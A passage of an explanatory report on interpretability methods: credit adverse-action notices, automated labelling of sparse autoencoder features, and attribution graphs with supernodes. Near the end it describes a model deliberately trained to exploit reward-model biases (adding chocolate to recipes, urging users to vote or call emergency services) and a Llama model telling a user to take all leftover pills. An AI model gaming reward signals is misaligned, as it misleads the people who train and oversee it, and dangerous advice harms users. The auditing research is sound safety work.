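Barocas and colleagues argue that the usefulness of these explanations depends on assumptions that are easy to overlook. One is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. An applicant can pay down a credit card but can only wait for a credit history to get longer.

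A second assumption is that the training data alone can put different features on a common scale. If two more years in a job and $2,000 less debt are equally common differences between past applicants, a lender might treat them as equally large changes. But the extra time in a job takes two years, while paying off $2,000 might take one applicant a month and be impossible for another.

Such explanations are also based on the assumption that features matter only for the credit decision. Someone who stays in a bad job to improve "time in job", for example, gets a better score but is worse off in other parts of their life.

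The remaining assumptions are about the model. It has to be stable, because an applicant may spend a year following advice based on a model that the lender has since replaced. It has to be monotonic, meaning that increasing a feature always pushes the result in the same direction. If a model scores applicants with three credit cards higher than those with none or ten, a letter that lists "number of credit cards" could lead an applicant to change that number in the wrong direction. Finally, the outcome has to be a yes or no, whereas lenders often also decide how much to lend and at what interest rate.

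Barocas and colleagues conclude that these explanations give decision makers unchecked power. In the invented example, a lender that didn't want to mention missed payments could choose a baseline that leaves them out. Barocas and colleagues also see a tension between making explanations useful and keeping the model hidden. If the lender sent the whole points table, applicants could work out which changes would be enough, but people trying to game the score could use it too.

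They also find a paradox in how such explanations aim to respect people's autonomy. For example, a lender might have to know a lot about an applicant's private life to judge which changes would be realistic for them.

Some of these problems can be fixed without a longer list. "Time in job: less than two years" is still one item, but it also shows that the time was too short, a detail Regulation B lets lenders omit.

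### Whether applicants understand the reasons

Regulation B is evidence that lawmakers and regulators considered a few named factors usable without an account of why they matter. It doesn't show whether applicants understand those factors. The CFPB cites no research for its advice about four reasons, and its 2022 circular supports its claims about consumer education with the Senate report and a court decision. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* also relies on legislative history when it credits the notices with making lending more transparent. These sources record what Congress hoped for in 1976, and even decades of compliance by lenders wouldn't show whether those hopes were met.

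Cau and Spano's loan experiment doesn't answer the question either, because its participants played the lender and saw each applicant's details. A refused applicant instead gets a short list of reasons about their own circumstances and has to decide what to do next.

In a direct test, researchers could give participants a realistic credit file and a notice with two, four or eight reasons. Only some notices would state the direction of each effect. Participants would then choose which of several changes would most improve the applicant's chances, and researchers could check their answers against the model. To find out whether people can act on a notice, researchers would also have to follow real applicants until they applied again, because someone may understand "credit card balances" and still have no money to pay them down.

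## How research teams label millions of features

Unlike the inputs to a lender's model, the features a sparse autoencoder learns come without names, and it takes people a long time to work out what each one responds to. In a user study for *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, participants took 25 minutes on average to describe two image features from five example images each and then predict how the features would respond to images. At one minute per feature, a million features would take one person over eight years of full-time work, and the participants took more than ten times as long per feature.

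Research teams therefore have language models do the reading. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that several later studies reuse. The paper points out that even one public collection of autoencoders, covering all layers of two small Google models, would need tens of millions of labels.

### From activating texts to a label

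Research teams first collect texts that activate each feature. Paulo and colleagues ran the model they were studying on 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each feature fired. They then cut out passages of 32 tokens, marked the words that activated the feature and noted how strongly each word activated it.

A feature that responds to unusual text may rarely fire in such a sample. In one set of 131,000 features, about 30 per cent fired no more than 200 times, including 15 per cent that never fired. With text closer to the autoencoder's own training data, 1 per cent never fired. So whether a feature gets a well-supported label depends partly on which texts the team uses.

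A second language model then reads the marked passages and writes a label. If the marked words are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", the label might be "common idioms". The model is instructed to keep the description short and not to list several possible explanations. This keeps the labels readable but may discourage the model from reporting that a feature has two unrelated meanings.

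The choice of passages also affects the label. Labels based only on the strongest activations tend to be specific, but they often don't fit the weaker ones. If the passages cover the whole range of strengths, the labels fit more cases but can become too vague to be useful.

### Testing a label with detection and fuzzing

Next, the team checks whether the label predicts activation on new texts. In the detection test, another language model, called the scorer, reads the label and a few new passages and predicts which ones activate the feature.

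EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose that the scorer follows each label exactly and sees five passages that activate the feature, three with "don't stop" and two with "won't stop". It also sees five that don't activate it. These could be random passages without the word "stop", or close ones such as "the next bus stop". The results in this invented test would be:

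| Label | Activating passages found | Random passages rejected | Close passages rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The usual score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of activating passages found and the share of other passages rejected. For the label "stop", it is

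$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{5}{5} + \tfrac{5}{5}\right) = 100\% \quad\text{with random passages, and}\quad \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{5}{5} + \tfrac{0}{5}\right) = 50\% \quad\text{with close ones.}$$

The narrow label scores 80 per cent in both cases. A test with random passages therefore ranks an overly broad label above an overly narrow one, and can't distinguish the broad label from the correct one.

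Averaging the two shares matters because tests often contain more passages of one kind than the other. EleutherAI used 50 activating passages and 20 non-activating ones for each feature. A scorer that always answered "yes" would be right 71 per cent of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 50 per cent.

Paulo and colleagues use a test called fuzzing to check whether the label identifies the right words within a passage, which the detection test doesn't show. They mark some words in each passage, and the scorer judges whether those are the words that activate the feature. For a label about the "tight end" position in American football, the scorer should accept a passage with "tight end" marked and reject one about football coaches with only the word "about" marked.

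Fuzzing agreed better than detection with an older, slower test in which a language model predicts the feature's strength on every word. The rank correlations with that test were 0.70 for fuzzing and 0.44 for detection. But when EleutherAI inspected individual features, the scorer failed badly on passages with the wrong words marked, and EleutherAI suspected that the task was too hard for it. If so, a low fuzzing score may reflect a weak scorer instead of a bad label.

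Language models seem to write labels about as well as people do by these tests. Paulo and colleagues found that labels from Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models from 2024, scored about the same as human ones. The evidence about people is limited, however, because in EleutherAI's comparison one of the researchers labelled 35 features, while the models labelled 350. EleutherAI also notes that people don't necessarily write labels with these scores in mind, so a label that a person finds helpful might not score well.

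### What labelling cost in 2024

In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that interpreting 1.5 million features from GPT-2, a small and already old language model, would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. That is about a tenth of a cent per feature with Llama, just over half a cent with Claude and about 13 cents with the earlier methods.

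Most of the saving came from tests that used fewer tokens. To score a label on five passages, the older test needed about 24,000 tokens of input and 1,600 of output, because the scorer had to give a number for every word. Detection and fuzzing needed about 780 tokens of input and 12 of output.

These figures are out of date because both the models and their prices have changed. No team seems to have published a comparable total for 2026. Even at the 2024 price for Claude, labeling the 12 million active features in the largest set from Claude 3 Sonnet would cost about $68,000, excluding the cost of running the studied model. The earlier estimate for testing them on people was $43 million.

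### Labels that are too broad

Researchers can catch a vague label by having a language model write new text from it and checking whether that text activates the feature. *SAEExplainer* did this with labels from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing learned features, and tested two layers in each of three models. The table gives the lowest and highest share of texts that activated the feature across those six layers.

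| Who wrote the label | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Neuronpedia's default | 16% | 38% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 56% |
| *SAEExplainer*'s own model | 27% | 58% |

Newer models write better labels, but even theirs often fail this test. In one case, the default label described coding syntax and web development, but a text about an HTML template, which matched that label, didn't activate the feature at all. *SAEExplainer*'s model labeled the feature as being about the Dart programming language, and a text about Dart activated it strongly. A reviewer who read only the default label would expect the feature to respond to a much wider range of code than it does.

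A label can also miss what the examples have in common. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, looked for features that fire mainly on one language. They found 540 among about two million features in a small Llama model. Two of these fired mainly on English, but one label described "conversational and narrative fragments" and the other structural elements of formal writing. Neither mentioned English, perhaps because the labelling model treated English as the default.

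The median detection and fuzzing scores for these features were 0.75 and 0.76 (guessing would score 0.5). On average, when the scorer predicted that a feature would fire, it was right 85 per cent of the time, but it found only 64 per cent of the cases where the feature fired. Andrylie and colleagues conclude that most of the labels are faithful. However, missing more than a third of cases is a serious weakness for a reviewer who relies on the labels to find every relevant one.

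### Second meanings

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, give the example of a feature that fires on both Socrates and Los Angeles, but on only about one token in 10,000. A random set of test passages will probably contain neither, so the test can't show whether the label is right. In their version of detection, Paulo and colleagues avoid this problem by including passages that activate the feature.

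Testing a label on a sample of passages can still miss a meaning that is rare compared with the feature's main one. Suppose that 98 per cent of a feature's activations are about Socrates and 2 per cent are about Los Angeles, but the label mentions only Socrates. A test with 50 activating passages has about a 36 per cent chance of including none about Los Angeles. If it includes one, and the scorer misjudges only that passage, the label still has a balanced accuracy of 99 per cent. That score is fair for someone who wants a rough description of the feature, but a safety reviewer might care most about the 2 per cent that the label leaves out.

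Average scores can also mislead because they usually give every feature the same weight. Zhang and Wang measure a feature's dominance, which is its share of the total activation on an input. In the autoencoders they examined, the ten features that fired most often typically accounted for 7.8 per cent of total activation, and in some autoencoders for more than 30 per cent. They report that the most dominant features are systematically less interpretable and more likely to duplicate one another. A set of 1,000 labels could therefore be 99 per cent accurate and still have bad labels on the ten features that a reviewer sees most often.

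### Features that fail to fire

A feature may not fire on every text that fits its description, even if the description is accurate for the feature's examples. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it fires on such a text. To measure it, they gave a language model 15 texts that activated a feature, asked for ten similar ones, and calculated the share of the new texts that activated the feature. This method doesn't use labels, so a bad label can't cause a low score.

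Most features had high sensitivity. In sets of about 65,000 features from a small Google model, the average was 0.92 to 0.94. In sets of about a million, it was 0.85 to 0.87, so the share of failures roughly doubled. Sensitivity also fell with set size in a separate collection of smaller sets, which covered seven types of autoencoder.

A minority of features did much worse, including some that looked easy to interpret. Of 1,347 features whose labels predicted activation well, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 of those fired on at most a fifth.

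Human raters checked whether the generated texts that failed to activate the feature were simply poor imitations. They compared 102 texts, including 62 of these, with examples that activated the feature, without knowing where each text came from. They judged 79 per cent of the 62 "indistinguishable" from the examples, almost the same as the 83 per cent for texts that did activate the feature. They called only one of the 62 unrelated. They rated all 16 texts written for other features as unrelated or only weakly related.

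This is good evidence that the failures are real, although the sample was small and one of the researchers helped to rate the texts. The human check also covered only features that had scored well for interpretability. The wider study left out rare features and those that needed a longer context, which were about half of the features in the sets of 65,000 and 79 per cent in the largest set. Its averages therefore describe the more common and simpler features.

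One known cause is absorption. If an autoencoder has a feature for mathematics and another for algebra, training may favour using only the algebra feature on algebra, because that keeps fewer features active. The mathematics feature then doesn't fire on algebra, and a reader can't tell this from its label or examples. Tian and colleagues similarly point out that even if every text that activates a feature is a harmful request, the feature may not fire on all harmful requests. A reviewer who assumes a request is safe because the feature didn't fire could be wrong.

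Their results also help explain why so many texts written from labels fail to activate the feature. Features usually fired on texts that the language model had written from examples, but often didn't fire on texts it had written from a label. This comparison is only rough because the studies used different features. But Tian and colleagues also found in early trials that adding a label to the examples made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. They suspect that some labels are too general and imprecise. A language model therefore seems to lose much of the information when it turns examples into a short description.

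### Ways to improve labels

Several recent methods check a label before accepting it. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, test labels on sentences that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature, like the bus stop above. They also divide each label into components, so it can cover more than one meaning, and revise it in several rounds. *SAGE* (2025) uses a language model as an agent that proposes several explanations for a feature, tests them on the autoencoder and refines them.

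*SAEExplainer* builds this feedback into training. Its model proposes several labels for each feature, and another model writes texts from each label. The researchers measure how strongly the texts activate the feature, then train the labelling model to favour labels whose texts activate it strongly over labels that are merely plausible. Its labels produced more activating texts than the alternatives in all six comparisons. But the training counts only the strongest activation that a label's texts produce, so a label that mentions Socrates and omits Los Angeles could still get the highest score.

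In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) insert a feature's direction into a language model's activations and train the model to put the feature's meaning into words. This avoids collecting examples for each new feature, so labelling a new feature set could take much less work. The largest version's labels agreed with good existing labels for up to 81 per cent of features near the start of the list, which the autoencoder's training gives priority. Across the whole list, agreement was at best 56 per cent. For one late layer of the smallest model, it never exceeded 11 per cent. The existing labels are themselves inferred from examples, so agreement with them doesn't prove that a label is right, and a model trained on them may learn their mistakes.

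Examples of activating text are also a poor basis for labelling features whose main role is to influence the output. EleutherAI describes one such feature that fired on function words and punctuation with no obvious pattern. The labelling model could not interpret the feature until it was given the words the feature promoted, such as "her", "she" and "herself". Someone looking for signs of gender bias would want to find this feature, but a label based only on its activating texts would not show its link to gender.

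### Doubts about the benchmarks

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined SAEBench, the standard set of tests for comparing autoencoders. Two of the tests, which measure the effect of switching off selected features, gave some autoencoders lower scores the longer they had trained. Chanin concludes that researchers should stop using these two tests.

The labelling test was more repeatable. Over five runs on the same autoencoder, its average score was 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004. Scores from two single runs would have to differ by about 0.016 for the difference to mean much. But repeatable scores can still be wrong. Chanin checked other tests on artificial data in which the true features were known, but the labelling test could not be checked this way because that data contains no natural language.

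The labelling test also couldn't reliably distinguish four similar autoencoders, because scores varied more between training runs and between stages of training than between designs. A research team can use the score to notice a large drop in label quality, but a small improvement in the score is weak evidence that one feature set is easier to understand than another.

### Search tools and dashboards

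Most people see these labels in a search tool or a dashboard. On Neuronpedia, a user can read a feature's label and examples, type in text to see whether the feature activates, and strengthen or weaken the feature to see how the model's output changes.

*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for users who start with a concept instead of a feature. The user types a word such as "plant", and the program compares it with the labels of 16,384 features in each of the model's 26 layers. It suggests a more precise query, recommends a layer and displays the features on a map, with similar labels close together.

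When the user opens a feature, a chart shows where its label may be wrong. The program ranks sample passages by how strongly they activate the feature and by how closely they match the label. A passage that activates the feature strongly but matches the label poorly may reveal a second meaning. In the paper's example, a feature labelled as referring to plants also activated on "plant" meaning a factory.

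Li and colleagues tested the tool with 12 computer science students, all of whom had worked on language model research and knew something about sparse autoencoders. After training, the students had 20 minutes to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 to explore a topic of their choice. Their average ratings of the tool, on a five-point scale, ranged from 4.33 for ease of learning to 4.67 for the overall workflow and for willingness to use it again.

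The results are ratings and interview comments, so they don't show how often participants chose the right feature or whether they would have done as well on Neuronpedia. ConceptViz also gets its labels from Neuronpedia, where GPT-4o-mini wrote them. In *SAEExplainer*'s tests on other models, text based on labels from this source activated the feature in fewer than four cases out of ten.

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool for models that sort text into categories. It ranks features by the model's behaviour instead of by their labels. For a model that classifies news articles, a user can ask which features are most closely associated with mistaking science articles for business ones. The tool then calculates, for each feature, the share of the articles activating it that the model misclassified in this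 way. Because this calculation doesn't use the labels, a badly labelled feature can still reach the top of the list.

The ranking can place a feature linked to few errors above one linked to many. If a feature fires on four articles and the model makes the mistake on two, it scores 50 per cent. A feature that fires on 400 articles scores only 25 per cent if the model makes the mistake on 100 of them. SAEfarer shows how often each feature fires, so an attentive user can allow for this.

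Five doctoral students who study interpretability each explored the news model for 30 minutes. They generally found the rankings helpful, but asked for more context. With only a few words around each activation, they sometimes couldn't tell what a feature meant, or whether the model had misclassified an article or the article's category was wrong. Most also wanted to see all the features active on a text at once, and some wanted to find groups of features that fire together. One thought poor autoencoders would limit the tool's usefulness. Like the ConceptViz study, this one had no comparison group and didn't score the participants' conclusions.

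### What a reviewer can no longer see

People who label features by hand see the examples behind each label. When they use a search tool instead, they judge a list of results or a summary, so they can correct some mistakes but can't notice others.

Suppose a set contains 20 features related to poisons, and a search returns 30 results, 15 of which are relevant. The reviewer can open all 30, read the examples and discard the 15 irrelevant ones, but the results don't show that five relevant features are missing. Their labels may have been too vague or mentioned only another meaning.

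The display can hide features too. By default, the tool in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (2025) shows only features with a similarity score above 0.5. Users can change this threshold, but they may have no reason to if the first results look complete. The ConceptViz chart that exposes bad labels has the same limitation, because it appears only after the user opens the feature.

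A reviewer can avoid relying on labels by running the model on relevant text, such as known requests for instructions on making poison, and listing every feature that fires. This would find relevant features even if their labels are bad, but it would miss those that don't fire on these requests and return many unrelated ones. The random sample discussed earlier can give an upper bound on the share of bad labels, but it would probably miss a handful of important features.

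Another option is to search two sets of labels written by different models, then use a method that ecologists use to count animals. If the first search finds 15 relevant features, the second finds 12, and 9 appear in both, the estimated total is

$$\frac{15 \times 12}{9} = 20 .$$

The two searches found 18 different features, so about two are probably still missing. This estimate assumes that the two sets of labels fail independently. Language models that read the same examples will often make the same mistakes, and when they do, the true number of missing features is higher.

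## How researchers group features to explain one model output

A reviewer who wanted to know why a language model produced a particular word would have to read hundreds of active features for each token of the prompt, even if every feature had a good label. An attribution graph shows how these features affect one another and the output. Researchers prune the graph and merge related features into groups, called supernodes, until they can describe what is left in a sentence or two. Two Anthropic papers from March 2025 brought these steps together. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024.

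### Building the graph

The method uses a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. A transcoder uses a few active features to predict the output of a layer of neurons from that layer's input, rather than rebuilding an activation from itself. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features.

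Researchers replace the model's neurons with the transcoder to build a "replacement model" that computes with features. For a smaller research model, even the replacement built with the largest transcoder produced the same most likely next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. When researchers study one prompt, they therefore add correction terms, called error nodes, that exactly make up the difference. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token.

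With these parts fixed, the effect of a source feature *s* on a target feature *t* is a simple product:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where *aₛ* is the activation of the source and *w* is the weight of the connection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Dallas" feature is active at 5 and has a weight of 0.4 to a "Texas" feature, while a "state" feature is active at 2 and has a weight of 0.5. They contribute 2 and 1, so the "Texas" feature receives 3 in total and becomes active if that exceeds its threshold.

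The full graph has a node for every active feature at every token, as well as nodes for the prompt's tokens, the errors and the likely outputs. With the largest Haiku transcoder, an average of 235 features are active per token. A ten-token prompt therefore has about 2,350 feature nodes, which form about 2.8 million pairs. Ameisen and colleagues report that even short prompts can produce millions of connections.

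### Pruning the graph

To decide which nodes to keep, researchers estimate how much each one influences the output, directly or through other nodes. They ignore the signs of the connections and scale them so that those entering each node add up to 1. If *N* is the table of scaled connections, the total influence along paths of every length is

$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I - N)^{-1} - I,$$

where *I* is the identity matrix. Suppose the output "Austin" gets 0.7 of its input from a "say Austin" feature and 0.3 directly from a "Texas" feature, and "say Austin" gets half of its own input from "Texas". The influence of "Texas" is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65.

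By default, researchers keep the nodes that account for roughly 80 per cent of the influence on the output. The table shows how the cut-off changed one graph of how a model completed an acronym. Completeness is roughly the share of the input to the important nodes that comes from features still in the graph rather than from errors or removed nodes.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
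|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Removing the first 99 nodes lowers completeness by 0.04, while going from 55 nodes to 27 lowers it by 0.12. Completeness falls more per node removed as the graph gets smaller. Fifty-five nodes is a good result, because pruned graphs often have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

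### From features to a sentence about Dallas

The best-known example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". A person would work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. The model might do something similar, or it might have memorised the answer from its training data.

Lindsey and colleagues read examples of text that activate the features in the pruned graph, then sorted the features into supernodes by hand. One of the features related to Texas responds to law and government there. That detail doesn't matter for this prompt, so the feature can share a supernode with other "Texas" features. Other supernodes are "Dallas", "capital", "say Austin" and "say a capital", whose features promote the names of capitals.

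The explanation comes from the connections between supernodes. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, "capital" features activate "say a capital" features, and both routes promote "say Austin". The model answers "Austin" partly because it represents the state as Texas, then combines this with the request for a capital. Some "Dallas" features also promote "Austin" without going through "Texas".

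This sentence makes predictions about the original model, which the researchers tested by suppressing or activating whole groups of features:

| Change | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, but "say a capital" does not | As predicted, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The answer is no longer a capital | The model gives answers that are not capitals |
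| Suppress "Texas" and activate "California" | "Sacramento" | "Sacramento" |

The researchers chose the labels and groups before they ran the tests, so they couldn't adjust the groups to fit the results. The results are good evidence that the "Texas" features affect the answer. But the tests are coarse, because they change many features at once and researchers typically report the layer where the change has the greatest effect. Ameisen and colleagues found that their predictions were much less accurate many layers after a change than a few layers after it.

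### How often it works and how long it takes

Lindsey and colleagues report "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their case studies as successes. They say the rate is hard to quantify precisely. It also depends on what they found satisfying and how hard their prompts were, so another group might report a different rate.

Anthropic estimated that understanding a graph took a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of tens of words. Later papers give similar figures. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) estimates one to two researcher-hours for a full annotation, and *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) cites about two hours for an experienced person. At two hours per prompt and a success rate of one in four, each satisfying explanation would take eight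 hours, if failed attempts take as long as successful ones.

Lindsey and colleagues also write that, when the method works, a trained person can spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes. This may be consistent with the longer estimates, since spotting a promising path takes less time than labelling and grouping everything around it.

### What the diagrams leave out

The method causes some omissions. Researchers copy the attention patterns, so the graph can't show why the model drew on one token and not another. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that marks the correct option. But it didn't show how the model knew that 1945 was correct, which is what the question tested.

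Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) report in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* that dozens of attention components can affect a single connection in a graph. They train models further so that attention uses less than half a per cent of its usual links, with little loss of accuracy in predicting text. This makes the connections easier to trace, but the explanation then applies to the altered model rather than the original.

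Error nodes also leave gaps in an explanation. One user asked Haiku to write malware in oddly capitalised and scrambled words, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what led to the refusal. Safety reviewers are especially likely to meet this problem, because people who try to get around a model's safeguards often write unusual prompts.

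The graphs also show only active features by default. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active unless features for a familiar name suppress them. When the model invents an answer, the reviewer may need to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but the graph won't show them.

Researchers leave out more features when they draw the simplified diagram. In a graph for an addition problem, they may drop features that only indicate that the prompt is about numbers. The model needs these features, but they don't explain how it arrives at a particular sum. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately didn't measure how much of the output the simplified diagrams account for. They also left readers to judge whether the supernodes were coherent instead of measuring it.

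Researchers mislabelled many addition features when they relied on text examples alone, even though they could check each feature against every possible pair of two-digit numbers. For example, they labelled a feature as representing a sum ending in 5 when it actually detects one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9. The text examples fit both descriptions, but detecting the two numbers is an earlier step in the calculation. Ameisen and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for subtler subjects, such as the many features related to refusing a request.

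### Grouping by responses to probe prompts

Grouping features takes so long that several teams have tried to automate it. Ameisen and colleagues experimented with automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they wanted. In 2025, Birardi and Paulo introduced a method that groups features by how they respond to a few related prompts.

For the Dallas prompt, a language model writes probes such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin" and "A state in the United States is Texas". A program records where each feature fires most strongly and uses fixed rules to name the feature. One feature fired on "is" in the original prompt, which could mean it just responds to that word. Across the probes it fired on "is", "the" and "as", each time just before "capital", so the program named it "Say (capital)". Features with the same name and type of role form a supernode.

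Birardi and Paulo used Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The Dallas graph had 1,182 features, and the program put 458 of them into eight supernodes. People who annotated a graph for the same prompt put only 21 features into five supernodes.

They tested the groups by suppressing one state's features and amplifying those for Texas, to see whether the model would answer "Austin". This worked for 40 of the other 49 states with the program's groups and for 38 with the human-made groups. Random features never worked, and features chosen only for their influence worked for at most six states. The labels therefore identify features that do more than strongly influence the output.

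The comparison with people is weaker, because a difference of two states is negligible and people had annotated only the Texas side of each swap. A swap also counted as successful if any of several combinations of groups worked. Across all pairs of states, the program's groups succeeded 73 per cent of the time. The same method reached 78 per cent for book authors but only 19 per cent for painters' first names.

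### Grouping by functional role

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group units that have similar causes and effects. For each unit, the program calculates how much each word of the prompt contributes to its activation and how much the unit contributes to each likely output. It then compares two units on both counts and combines the results with a harmonic mean,

$$S = \frac{2ac}{a + c},$$

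where *a* is the similarity of their causes and *c* the similarity of their effects, with negative values set to zero. Suppose two units both respond to "Dallas", but one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it. If *a* is 0.9 and *c* is 0, an ordinary average would be 0.45, which might put them in the same group. The harmonic mean is 0, which keeps them apart.

The experiments used the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, not learned features, although the method can work with either. The researchers chose the number of groups themselves, using 64 for a set of questions about state capitals. Switching off a group labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced the probability of "Austin" from 96.5 to 52.7 per cent and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1 per cent.

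Arora and colleagues also compared a language model's descriptions with one expert's, for eight groups of features that researchers had made by hand. A second language model read each description and predicted the group's causes or effects. For causes, the predictions had an average correlation with the true values of 0.78 using the expert's descriptions and 0.77 using the first model's. For effects, the averages were 0.65 and 0.81. However, the first model's scores are for the best of 20 attempts at each description. The test also measures how useful a description is to a language model.

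### Grouping by description

In the simplest method, Patel and colleagues use a language model, GPT-5 mini, to describe and group the features. The model describes each feature from five examples and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the descriptions of the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigns the rest in batches, and merges or drops groups in a final pass. This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph of 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for a graph of 585.

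Patel and colleagues tried this method on 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. The method produced a supernode for the intermediate step in 97 of them. People reviewed the other three graphs and found that the method had missed relevant features in two and that the third contained none. Suppressing the recovered supernodes made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely.

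These questions favour the method because researchers already knew the intermediate step and had studied this type of question closely. The 97 per cent can't be compared with Anthropic's success rate of about a quarter, which covers many kinds of prompts and requires a satisfying explanation, not just one expected group. On arithmetic, the same method gave labels too coarse to show the known steps.

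Patel and colleagues also compared their automated groups with groups that people had made when annotating 15 graphs. In one test, a language model read a description of a group and had to pick which one of ten feature descriptions belonged to it. The model was right 67 per cent of the time for the groups made by people and 81 to 83 per cent for automated groups of similar size. In another test, it had to identify texts that activate the group's features, and it scored about 82 per cent for both kinds of group.

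The first test favours groups whose members have similar descriptions, and the program grouped features by that similarity. People may instead group features that do the same job on one prompt, as the Texas law feature does in the Dallas case. A language model also described every group, including those made by people, so the test didn't use the annotators' own labels.

| Method | Where people's judgement came in | What a program or language model measured |
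|---|---|---|
| Probe prompts | One human-annotated graph for comparison | Whether swapping groups changed the model's answer |
| Functional role | The number of groups, eight hand-made groups and one expert's descriptions | How well descriptions predicted causes and effects, and the result of switching groups off |
| Descriptions | 15 human-annotated graphs and a review of the three failures | How recognisable the groups were, and the result of suppressing or amplifying them |

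The swap and suppression tests are the strongest evidence in the table, because the model's answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the labels. But none of these results measures whether reading the finished diagram helps a person understand the model better. A group can have a strong effect that a reader wouldn't expect from its label, as with the disclaimer feature in Qwen.

### Looking for a flaw

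Lindsey and colleagues also studied a model that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit the known biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One bias was giving higher scores to recipes that included chocolate, even where it didn't belong. Others led the trained model to break off an answer and tell the user to vote or call the emergency services.

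The graphs contained features related to reward model biases. To the researchers' surprise, these features were active in every dialogue between a user and the assistant, even where no bias was relevant. In a sample of 50, suppressing the features reduced the share of answers that mentioned the emergency number to 6 per cent and the share that mentioned voting to zero.

The explanation was less clear-cut in the chocolate case, where the model answered "chocolate" when asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup. Suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables", but general cooking features, such as those for herbs, accounted for most of the push towards chocolate. A reviewer who looked only at the bias features would have missed the stronger cause.

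In 2026, Arora and colleagues studied a flaw in Llama 3.1 8B that nobody had deliberately introduced. An automated search by other researchers had found that the model would sometimes tell a hurried user with five leftover pills to take them all. Arora and colleagues traced about 150 variants of the prompt and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. With no neurons altered, 28 per cent of answers to the original prompt were harmful. Switching off a group of 13 neurons that respond to "pills" raised this to 88 per cent, and doubling the activity of a group that responds to the word "ridiculous" raised it to 90 per cent. A language model judged which of the 50 answers in each test were harmful. It also rated 21 per cent of answers incoherent with the "pills" group switched off, up from 5 per cent.

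A reader could not have worked out from the labels alone which groups to switch off. Switching off the group labeled "medication safety deflection" reduced harmful answers to zero, even though a reader could easily take that label to mean that the group protects the user.

In both investigations, the researchers knew about the bad behaviour before they looked for its causes. Patel and colleagues tried a more open search of 1,000 graphs for Wikipedia extracts. A language model rated how interesting the graphs were and passed ten to the researchers, who found two worth reporting. In one, features for rivers were active before the model being studied completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", the start of a river's name. This shows that the search can find something unexpected, but not how many interesting graphs the rating model rejected.

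None of these investigations compared people who had the features or neurons with people who didn't, so they can't show how much the graphs helped. A fairer test is a blind audit, in which separate teams examine the same model without knowing what flaw was planted in it, and only some teams get the features. Including models with no planted flaw would show how often teams report flaws that aren't there.

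Lindsey and colleagues warn against relying on their method for safety audits. They think it is very likely to miss the computation that matters, so a search that finds no problem should make a reviewer only slightly more confident that a model is safe.

### A reason or a shorter list

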